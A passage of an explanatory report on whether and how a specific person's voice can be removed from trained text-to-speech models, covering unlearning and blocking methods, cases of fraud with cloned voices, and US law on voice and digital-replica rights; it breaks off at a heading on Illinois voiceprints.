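# Removing a specific person's voice from speech synthesis systems after training

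## What is a voice to a speech model, and what would removing it mean?

A text-to-speech (TTS) model synthesizes speech from written text. Current models can do this in almost anyone's voice, given a few seconds of that person talking, called the reference audio. This is known as zero-shot voice cloning because the model needs no further training on the new voice. It helps people who have lost their speech and is useful in film dubbing, but it has also made impersonation easy. Someone who objects may ask the developer to remove their voice from a model that has already been trained. Whether the developer can do so depends on how the model represents voices.

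The way speech systems represent a voice has changed over time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the earliest practical systems as stitching sentences together from recorded fragments of one speaker, with a new database required for each new voice. A voice in these systems was a collection of recordings, and it could be removed by deleting them. The statistical systems that followed generated sound from a compact set of parameters, which made them more flexible, but they sounded rather flat. Neural networks became the dominant approach after 2016, when Google's WaveNet showed that a network could generate realistic waveforms.

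### Voices by label and voices by example

The first neural systems with many speakers kept something close to that arrangement. *Deep Voice 2* (Arık, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) described a system built at Baidu that gave each speaker a short list of numbers, random at first, which training adjusted along with the rest of the network. The speakers shared nearly all the other weights (the numbers set in training that determine what a network does). When the user chose a speaker's label, the program looked up the matching list and fed it into the network at several points. One model learned hundreds of voices this way, from less than half an hour of speech per person.

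Removing a voice in this design mostly means deleting the person's row from a table, so that ordinary users can no longer select that person's label. Some trace of the person presumably stays in the shared weights, and someone with the weights and new recordings of the person could train a new row.

A year later, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, replaced the table with a second network. They trained this "speaker encoder" to tell whether two recordings come from the same person, using 36 million utterances from 18,000 people. It turns a few seconds of speech into a list of 256 numbers, and the synthesis network then speaks in the voice matching that list. At the time, the copies of unseen speakers (people whose recordings were not in the training data) were mediocre. Listeners rated their similarity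 to the real speaker at 3.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.22 for seen speakers (people whose recordings were in the training data) and 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person.

Jia and colleagues also fed the synthesis network random lists of numbers, and it produced natural speech in voices unlike any in the training data. So the network had learned a space of possible voices rather than a fixed set. Any given person's voice is a location in that space, so there is no row to delete for that person.

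### From text to sound in a current system

Research on removal has mostly used three zero-shot systems: VoiceBox, F5-TTS and StyleTTS2. F5-TTS (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) is the easiest to follow through a single generation.

Suppose a user wants to hear the woman in a five-second clip say "Please call me back tonight". The user supplies the clip, its transcript, and the new sentence. The program converts the clip into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each instant. F5-TTS uses 100 bands and about 94 time steps per second. The program uses the number of characters in the two texts to estimate how long the new sentence should last. It then creates a spectrogram long enough for both, with the clip at the front and the rest blank, and lines up the letters of both texts alongside it, padded with filler to the same length.

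The canvas starts as random noise. The network takes in the noise, the clip and the text, and outputs a direction in which to change every value on the canvas. A numerical solver takes a small step that way, consults the network again, and continues until the noise has become a spectrogram of speech. The training behind this is simple to write down. Take a real spectrogram x₁ and a noise sample x₀, and mix them in proportion t, a number between 0 and 1:

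x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the straight line from noise to speech. After generation, the program discards the part of the spectrogram that corresponds to the clip and passes the rest to a vocoder, a separate network that turns a spectrogram into a sound waveform.

This procedure uses no speaker labels. During training, Chen and colleagues hid between 70 and 100 percent of each recording and had the network fill the gap from the transcript and any remaining audio. To fill it well, the network has to continue in the same voice. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) had already trained Meta's model of the same name on this kind of task, using 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, also without speaker labels. Such a network learns a general rule, to continue in the voice of the surrounding audio, and the rule works even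 for people who do not appear in the training data.

StyleTTS2 (Li, Han and colleagues, *StyleTTS 2*) uses an encoder to compress the reference audio into a style vector, a fixed-length list of numbers covering both the sound of the voice and its manner of speaking. A small diffusion model (one that generates by removing noise in steps) uses that vector and the text to produce a style for the new sentence, and a decoder then generates the waveform without a separate vocoder. The voice therefore passes through a bottleneck, which VoiceBox and F5-TTS lack, and this gives an engineer an obvious place to intervene. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) retrained only the diffusion model for this reason.

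### Measuring whether two voices match

To say whether a voice is gone, researchers need a way to compare voices. The usual tool is a speaker verifier, a separate model that judges whether two recordings come from the same person. It converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds, and its training pushes embeddings of one person together and those of different people apart. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

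similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Scores depend heavily on the verifier, so a score means little unless the verifier is known. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports similarities of 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766 for the same system on three verifiers.

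A broken model that produces only static would also score low on similarity to the removed speaker, so researchers report the word error rate too. This is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the generated audio. After a successful removal, both the similarity and the word error rate are low.

Neither number measures whether a person would recognise the voice. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected nearly 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on whether two recordings came from the same person, and compared them with the scores of eleven speech models. The best model accounted for 61 percent of the variation that any model could have explained. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) found worse agreement on a smaller set of Scottish and Australian voices. Scores from two common verifiers barely correlated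 with listeners' ratings of speaker similarity, though cleaning up the recordings may have contributed. A removal that satisfies a verifier could therefore still leave a voice that the speaker's colleagues would recognise.

### How good the copies are in 2026

Listeners in Tang and Groh's study heard the voices of 100 American public figures. Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system, made the clones from excerpts of interviews and podcasts on YouTube. Recordings averaged 11.6 seconds. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for two real recordings of one person made on different occasions, and 26 percent for recordings of two different people of similar accent, age and sex.

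An earlier experiment, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found a higher acceptance rate, with the median participant judging the clone to be the same person in 83 percent of trials. But its participants were also far better at matching real recordings, with a median of 100 percent. The two studies roughly agree that listeners accepted a clone about five sixths as often as a real recording of the same person.

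Results vary a good deal around that average. For about a quarter of the clone pairs in Tang and Groh's data, most listeners said "different person". Accent is a known weakness of voice clones. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people told real recordings of themselves from clones with 87 percent accuracy, relying mainly on accent and rhythm, which strangers would not know.

Voice cloning has little room left to improve on automatic measures. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports a word error rate of 1.49 percent and a speaker similarity of 0.700 for English, and cloning across 11 languages. According to Zhong and colleagues, recent models match or exceed real recordings on similarity scores. Lertpetchpun and colleagues put the minimum audio needed to clone a voice at about three seconds.

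### Three things "removal" can mean

A developer who agrees to remove a voice could be agreeing to any of three quite different jobs.

Removing a voice can mean deletion, which is taking the person's recordings out of the training data and undoing their influence on the model's weights. The strict version is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model from scratch without the recordings. Of the different senses of removal, deletion is the closest to the right to erasure in European data-protection law.

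Removing a voice can also mean taking away the model's ability to reproduce it, whatever the training data contained. Lertpetchpun and colleagues call this "capability erasure" and distinguish it from unlearning data. In voice redaction, the developer attempts this directly by changing the trained weights so that the model produces a different voice when given reference audio of that person.

The company running the model can also refuse to provide the voice. It might check reference audio against a list of people who have opted out, or alter the model's internal activity while it generates speech. This is called inference-time blocking, and it leaves the stored weights unchanged. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents a method of this type for F5-TTS.

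Suppose a voice actor's studio recordings were in the training set, so there is something to delete. If she objects that a company used her work without paying, deletion may be all she wants. If she fears that clients will clone her voice instead of hiring her, deletion helps very little, because they can use her online demo reel as reference audio. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that VoiceBox, when retrained without ten of its speakers, copied those ten almost as well as the original model had. To prevent cloning, she needs redaction, which may be harder in her case, since Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that speakers seen in training were harder to suppress than unseen ones.

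A celebrity's hours of online interviews may or may not be in a given training set, and a developer who gathered speech from the open web might struggle to find every clip. Their inclusion hardly matters for cloning, since anybody can download ten seconds of an interview and give it to the model. Blocking suits the celebrity fairly well as long as the model stays on a company's servers, because the company can easily get samples to check requests against. It fails once the weights are public, as they are for Chen and colleagues' F5-TTS, because anyone running the model on their own computer can leave out the check. A redaction made before release would be part of the published weights, but it wouldn't change copies of an earlier version.

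A private person whose only public recording is an eight-second voicemail that somebody posted is almost certainly in no training set. Retraining without her data would then mean retraining on the same data, which changes nothing for her. Yet eight seconds is more than enough to clone her voice. Lee and colleagues expect most real opt-out requests to come from people outside the training data, which would make her the typical applicant and the first meaning of removal mostly irrelevant.

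Redaction and blocking could both help her in principle, but she would have to give the company a recording it never had, and the company would have to verify that the voice is hers. Neither step is necessary for the actor. The amount of audio she must provide depends on the method. The blocking method of Lee and colleagues works from a single utterance. Kim and colleagues, who edited weights, had about twenty minutes per speaker and set aside five of those minutes for testing. She would also have to repeat the process with every developer whose model might be used against her.

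### The goal in formal terms

Kim and colleagues wrote down what a model should do after removal. Call the original model θ and the changed one θ⁻. Each takes reference audio x and a text y. Write f for a removed speaker, whose voice the model should stop reproducing, and r for a retained speaker, meaning anyone else. The original model speaks y in the voice of whoever is in the reference audio. The changed model should satisfy two conditions:

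θ⁻(x_r, y) ≈ y, spoken in the voice of r

θ⁻(x_f, y) ≈ y, spoken in a voice other than f's

The conditions do not depend on what was in the training data, so they apply to both the voicemail case and the actor. They also rule out simply making the model produce noise for f, because it must still speak the text clearly.

Kim and colleagues add a requirement missing from the formula, that the substitute voice should vary from one generation to the next. If the model always raised f's pitch by the same amount, a user could recover the voice by lowering it again. Lertpetchpun and colleagues set a slightly different target: given reference audio of f, the model should produce the voice of a randomly chosen retained speaker. That meets the second condition, but the retained speakers are also real people, who may not want their voices used as substitutes.

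Oddly, removing a private person's voice by making a model treat it differently from all others adds information about her to the weights. The model must be able to distinguish her voice, which it had no particular need to do before the change.

The harder problem is that the conditions separate f from every "other" speaker, but different people can sound alike. Tang and Groh's listeners mistook two real people for one in about a quarter of judgments when accent, age and sex were similar. An edit broad enough to cover f with a cold, on a bad line or in a whisper will probably also cover some people who merely sound like f. Those people will lose the use of their own voices in that model without having asked for removal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and leave open how a developer should settle it.

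## What fraud has been committed with cloned voices, and would removal have prevented it?

The main reason to want one's voice removed from a model is fear of impersonation. Since 2019, fraudsters have used cloned voices, or voices their victims believed were cloned, against companies, politicians and families. Removal could have hindered them only if the person they imitated had requested it beforehand and the fraudster had used a model whose developer had complied. In most cases nobody has publicly identified the tool, and in several the evidence of cloning is weak.

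### Company executives

The earliest well-known case dates from March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy firm took a phone call from someone he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he paid, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

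The story comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which would not name either company. According to a summary by the security company Sophos, the insurer's fraud expert said that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his speech. This is one man's impression of a phone call, and a talented mimic could have given him the same impression. The insurer believed that the caller had used commercially available software, according to Packet Storm's *Forget email*, but neither the software nor the caller has been publicly identified. The technology of the time also gives some reason to doubt that the voice was cloned. A year earlier, the system built by Jia and colleagues copied unfamiliar speakers only moderately well from a few seconds of audio, though a fraudster with hours of the boss's speeches could have done better by training a model on them.

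A much larger loss followed at Arup, the British engineering and design firm. In mid-January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first, but he joined a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Following their instructions, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) converts to $25.6 million. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police received a report on 29 January, after all the money had gone.

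Cloning is better established in the Arup case than in the energy firm's. Police described the fraud as a deepfake within days, and Arup later confirmed that "fake voices and images" were used, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. Accounts differ on how many people in the meeting were fake. Fortune describes deepfakes of several staff members, while the law firm Stewarts mentions only one, of the finance chief. The employee also saw faces, so it is hard to know how much the voices contributed. Police had made no arrests when Stewarts wrote its account.

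### Politicians

The Biden robocall is the only case here in which the voice-cloning tool is publicly known. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded message in a voice like President Biden's that discouraged them from voting in the primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the audio for $150. He used ElevenLabs, which offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

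The legal results were mixed. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The fine was for disguising where the calls came from, and the FCC (2024) had proposed it that May for "apparent spoofing violations". The criminal case was about the message itself, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

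In early February 2025, callers using the name and apparently the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, contacted some of the country's richest business owners. They asked for money to free journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, an oil magnate and former president of the football club Inter Milan, paid about €1 million. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reported that the families behind the drug maker Menarini and the gun maker Beretta also filed complaints but had not paid. It described the use of an AI-generated voice as an allegation. The callers also posed as Crosetto's staff and as a general (LaPresse, 2025), so any cloned voice was at most one part of the scam.

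Unusually, investigators found the money, and Milan prosecutors blocked nearly €1 million in a Dutch bank account within days of the payment. By mid-February, prosecutors were investigating two people, both Dutch nationals according to ANSA (2025).

In mid-June 2025, someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal and left voicemails in an artificial version of his voice, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). The evidence for cloning comes from a State Department cable of 3 July and a senior official who spoke to reporters (Goldman, 2025). US authorities suspected that the impersonator was seeking access to information or accounts, but had not identified the culprit when ASIS International, an association of security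 professionals, covered the case. It was probably not an isolated attempt, since the FBI issued public warnings about impersonators of senior US officials in May and December 2025.

### Families

In a family-emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, or someone acting for that relative, and asks for money immediately. In June 2025 a court sentenced a New York man to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families this way. Victims told a local newspaper that the callers had used AI to mimic their relatives, and one described a call with "my son's voice full of terror". The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies* (2026) quotes these accounts and adds that police in one New Hampshire county investigated dozens of similar reports in 2024.

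The court sentenced the man for the theft, but the evidence of cloning is what the victims believed they had heard. Fraudsters ran this scam long before voice cloning existed. A stranger sobbing over a bad phone line can pass for a son, especially if the parent has only a few seconds to think.

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked four companies that sell voice cloning, including ElevenLabs, what they were doing to deter scammers. In August, ConsumerAffairs covered a congressional hearing on AI scams and also reported on David Amron, a doctor who had discovered advertisements that appeared to show him making a sales pitch. His case shows that people of modest fame can be worth imitating, since a fraudster selling a treatment needs a credible doctor more than a celebrity.

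### What the official figures count

Neither the FBI nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, publishes a separate count of voice-cloning fraud. The closest figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* noted that the report has a section on AI for the first time. That section covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of all losses reported to the center that year.

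This category covers every complaint that mentions AI. It therefore includes complaints from people who exchanged messages with a chatbot or only suspected AI, and it misses those from people who never noticed that a voice was synthetic. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI was involved.

Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI total. The fraudsters often use AI to keep up thousands of written conversations at once, though some also fake the faces and voices of celebrities and executives. The category closest to voice cloning is "distress" scams, the FBI's term for family-emergency calls, which cost victims a little over $5 million. Victims lost another $30 million to AI-related business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. That sum covers both machine-written emails and cloned voices.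 For comparison, Arup's single loss was $25.6 million.

People over 60 filed about 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but reported about 39 percent of the money lost.

The FTC's figures are larger and less specific. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, put reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion. Impostor scams accounted for more than a million reports and over $3.5 billion in losses. *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) attributes $1 billion of that to criminals posing as businesses and $920 million to those posing as government bodies. Many of these criminals may never have spoken to anyone, since fraudsters of all kinds most often made contact by text message. The FTC's database also includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

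Both agencies receive reports of only a fraction of the fraud. The FTC cites research in which just 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and it estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that gaps in the data prevent agencies from calculating the total number of scam complaints. Hassan's office repeated a forecast that US losses will reach $40 billion a year by 2027, but that forecast, which ConsumerAffairs calls an industry estimate, covers every kind of generative AI.

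The total amount fraudsters have taken with cloned voices is therefore unknown, but in the FBI's figures, scams using a relative's cloned voice account for a small share of reported AI-related losses.

### Whether people can hear the difference

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid) tested clones made with ElevenLabs, the service Carpenter used for the robocall. ElevenLabs cloned the voices of 220 American speakers, each from two recordings, and 604 people recruited online listened to real and cloned clips averaging about five seconds.

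One group of 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether both came from the same person. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were synthetic. These listeners usually accepted a clone as the real speaker, but the median participant mistook two real people with similar voices for one person in only 11 percent of trials, so they were not simply answering "same" to everything.

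The other 300 participants heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than guessing on the clones.

Targets of fraud, by contrast, often know the voice, which should help them, but they are also hurried or frightened and have no reason to listen for signs of AI. A conversation may give them a better chance. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for clips based on someone reading aloud and 77 percent for clips based on spontaneous answers. The spontaneous clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They tentatively advise keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. But nobody can question a robocall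 or a voicemail, the forms in which the imitations of Biden and Rubio arrived.

Newer experiments give little reason to expect that people will get better at recognising cloned voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, from September 2025, listeners tended to judge voice clones as human. Overall, they did not rate synthetic voices as more human than real ones, though researchers have found that effect with AI-generated faces. The clones were made with cheap, easily available tools and limited audio. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, participants' brains responded differently to real and synthetic speech after brief training, but their answers were no more accurate. The researchers take this as a hint that more specialised training might work.

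If people can't reliably catch a clone, stopping a model from producing it in the first place looks more attractive.

### Which cases removal could have stopped

The person who would have to ask for removal is usually not the person who loses the money.

| Case | Who would have had to ask | Whom the fraudster approached | Cloning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy firm, 2019 | Head of the German parent company | Head of the British subsidiary | Commercial software, in the insurer's opinion |
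| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer, perhaps colleagues too | Finance employee | Unknown |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Joe Biden | New Hampshire voters | ElevenLabs |
| Crosetto calls, 2025 | Guido Crosetto | Massimo Moratti and other business owners | Unknown |
| Rubio messages, 2025 | Marco Rubio | Foreign ministers and US officials | Unknown |
| New Hampshire families, sentence in 2025 | The relatives whose voices the victims heard | Members of their families | Unknown |

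No known case involves both a removal request made in advance and a fraudster who chose a model changed to honour it. There is no sign that any of these people had asked a developer to remove their voice, and in every case except Biden's it is impossible to say which developer they should have asked.

The robocall comes closest to a fraud that removal would have prevented. A sitting president is an obvious target, recordings of him are plentiful, and his staff could have sent a request to the leading voice-cloning companies before the election. If ElevenLabs had redacted or blocked his voice, Carpenter could not have made the recording there.

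But Carpenter would have noticed the problem at once, and he could have used another service. Hassan's letters cite a 2024 investigation in which the news outlet Proof examined eight popular cloning services and found few safeguards against copying a voice without consent. Kramer could also have hired an impressionist. Removal at ElevenLabs would probably have stopped that recording, but it would have stopped the call only if Kramer and Carpenter had given up after one failure. Barrington, Cooper and Farid see the same weakness in watermarks, which are inaudible marks that identify a voice as synthetic. They argue that unless every provider adds watermarks, scammers will move to one that doesn't.

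Rubio and Crosetto could have made the same requests as Biden, but whether those requests would have helped depends on who was imitating them. An opportunist might well use the best-known commercial service and give up if it fails. An organised group is more likely to run a downloaded model on its own computers, where a request to an online service would have no effect.

Some of these fraudsters may have used voice conversion instead of text-to-speech. Voice conversion changes one person's speech into another person's voice as they talk, which can make it easier to use in a live conversation. The energy firm's executive took a live call, and the Arup employee sat in a live meeting. Removing the German boss or the finance chief from every text-to-speech model would not have affected a separate voice-conversion program.

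For executives, the difficulty is mostly in foreseeing the need for removal. A large company could submit recordings of everyone with authority over payments, much as it registers trademarks, and do so again as people join and new models come out. Before January 2024, few finance chiefs would have seen a reason to do this. Arup might also have needed requests from the other colleagues impersonated in the meeting.

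Removal would have helped the New Hampshire families least. A son would have had to foresee that someone would use his voice to frighten his parents, and then send recordings of himself to every company whose software a criminal might pick. Even if the software had then produced a different young man's voice, crying, a few parents would probably still have paid. Almost anyone with a family could be imitated like this, so an effective removal list would have to include most of the population. It would be simpler for companies to refuse to clone any voice without its owner's consent.

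Criminals have also used cloned voices to get past voice-based authentication at businesses, according to Biometric Update. These systems rely on a speaker verifier, so a substitute voice that might fool a frightened parent should fail the check. Here a drop in speaker similarity would directly protect the customer, if the criminal had no other model to try.

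## What rights does a person have over a copy of their voice?

Fraud is illegal whatever voice the caller uses, but many unwanted copies involve no fraud, such as those a company uses in an advertisement or audiobook. In the United States, a person copied this way relies mainly on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Courts applied it to voices in cases about advertisements that imitated famous singers, and it still suits such cases best. It is easier to enforce against someone who exploits a copy than against the company whose model made it.

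### Imitated singers

In the mid-1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford commercial. Her manager refused. The agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture, so her legal claim was based only on her voice.

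In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, a federal appeals court held that under California law, a seller commits a tort (a civil wrong) by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product (Noonan, 1988). The ruling reversed Midler's loss in the trial court. She could not rely on copyright because "a voice is not copyrightable". California's publicity statute lists "voice" among the things that nobody may use without permission, but Noonan reasoned that it did not apply because the commercial used the voice of Hedwig, the singer who imitated Midler. A company accused of cloning could similarly argue that synthetic speech only imitates a voice and does not use it. The University of Oregon's *J385*, a course page on communication law, lists Midler's award as $400,000.

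Tom Waits had a public policy of not doing commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay advertised a new flavour of Doritos on more than 250 radio stations with a song performed by Stephen Carter, who had spent over ten years perfecting a Waits impression. The advertising agency's executive producer was worried enough to record a second version with another singer, but Frito-Lay picked Carter's. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the misuse of his voice. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, Boochever (1992) upheld both sums and rejected the argument that federal copyright law overrides state claims of this kind.

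In the Waits case, the court distinguished a singer's voice from his style, which anyone may copy. The trial judge told the jurors that people familiar with Waits's voice had to have believed he was singing, and that a song that only reminded them of him was not enough. This test depends on what human listeners believe, so a score from a speaker verifier would not settle it.

These rulings apply only when a voice is distinctive and widely known, and someone deliberately imitates it for a commercial purpose. They do not protect a private person whose only public recording is a voicemail, because that person's voice is not widely known. Neither ruling addresses someone who only supplies the means of imitation.

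### Statutes on digital replicas

Legislators have since written rules for digital replicas, the legal term for realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and defines "voice" to include a simulation. It forbids knowingly making someone's voice available to the public without authorisation. This can apply to both the person who posts a clone and the platform that distributes it. The person copied can seek an injunction (a court order to stop), damages and the profits from the use. A record company that has an exclusive contract with a singer can also sue on the singer's behalf.

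The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A model trained on one singer's albums and posted online under her name fits this description well. The provision is harder to apply to a general zero-shot system, which can imitate anybody, because its developer can point to uses such as audiobooks, dubbing and customers cloning their own voices. The singer is nonetheless equally exposed to both kinds of model.

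California passed two laws on digital replicas in 2024. Assembly Bill 1836 forbids making or distributing a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film, television programme or sound recording without the rights holder's consent. The rights holder can recover at least $10,000 for a violation. Assembly Bill 2602 makes a clause in a living performer's contract unenforceable if it allows a replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and was agreed without a lawyer or union representing the performer. The law binds the employer but provides no damages, and it doesn't cover a stranger who clones the performer's voice from a demo reel, because the two have no contract.

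New York adopted a similar contract rule, which took effect in January 2025. Its older Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and lets that person sue for an injunction and damages. A separate section from 2021 covers digital replicas of dead people. Until the Lovo case, it was unclear whether the older law covered synthetic copies of living people's voices.

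Congress has been considering the NO FAKES Act of 2026. According to Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, the bill would give every individual a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones. Senator Chris Coons introduced it on 20 May 2026, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Judiciary Committee OKs 'NO FAKES Act'*. On 18 June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously and sent it to the full Senate. The Office of Congresswoman María Elvira Salazar (2026) describes a companion bill in the House of Representatives. The maximum penalty would be $750,000, and senators signalled possible revisions before the full Senate votes, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*.

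An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, had a provision like Tennessee's on tools. It applied to products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, so it probably would not have covered most general cloning models. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the other lead sponsor in the Senate, argued in a statement on the committee vote that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit someone's voice (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026), but a right to sue is of little use against a scammer whom nobody can identify.

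### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sold recordings to anonymous buyers who turned out to work for Lovo, a company selling text-to-speech subscriptions. They later discovered that subscribers could generate speech in voices called "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Lovo acknowledged creating both voices from the actors' recordings. Lehrman and Sage sued in May 2024, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim.

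Judge Oetken ruled on the request to dismiss *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* in July 2025. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo's agents had agreed in writing to limited uses |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | "Voice" includes a recognisable synthetic copy |
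| New York consumer-protection law | Survived | Lovo allegedly promised subscribers rights it did not have |
| Copyright: Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo had played part of it in promotional material |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover new sounds that imitate it |
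| Contributory copyright infringement | Dismissed | The actors did not show that any subscriber had copied the original recordings |
| False association, under federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product and did not work as a brand |
| False advertising, under the same law | Dismissed | Lovo had marketed the voices as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no loss that fraud law compensates |
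| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces claims of this kind |

The ruling on the Civil Rights Law matters most for other people because it does not depend on a contract or on owning a recording. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that the 2021 section on replicas of the dead implied that the law left out replicas of the living. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait, so legislators did not need to add living people to the new section, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. The invented names did not excuse Lovo either. He added that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under the same law.

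Oetken also considered whether the claim came too late. A person normally has one year from first publication to sue under this law, and Lovo had used the voices publicly for longer than that. But a cloning service keeps producing new speech, and he thought this might count as publishing again and restart the year.

Lovo made, named and advertised these two voices itself. The ruling does not decide what happens when a company provides only a zero-shot model and a customer supplies the clip. Such a company has not chosen to sell any particular person's voice, and it would probably argue that only the customer has used the voice in the clip.

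The copyright rulings are discouraging for anyone hoping to control a voice by owning recordings of it. Federal law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, and Oetken applied this rule to software as courts had to human mimics. He treated training separately because it may require copying the recordings themselves. He invited the actors to explain their claim better and did not decide whether such copying would be fair use, a defence that permits some uses without a licence. The legal blogger Tushnet (2025) called the opinion "a useful map" in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, although she had doubts about the details.

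The actors amended the claim. Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed that September, asked the court to dismiss it again. In their October reply, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025), the actors argued that they had now properly alleged infringement through training and described the harm to the market for their recordings. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called their explanation a "word salad" and argued that it still did not identify which exclusive right training had violated.

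The court was due to hear that motion on 16 June 2026, but Lovo filed for liquidation bankruptcy first, and the judge paused the case on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the company estimated its assets at $245,224. Lehrman and Sage, who had also hoped to represent every other voice actor whom Lovo had copied without permission, may collect very little even if they eventually win.

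### Voiceprints in Illinois

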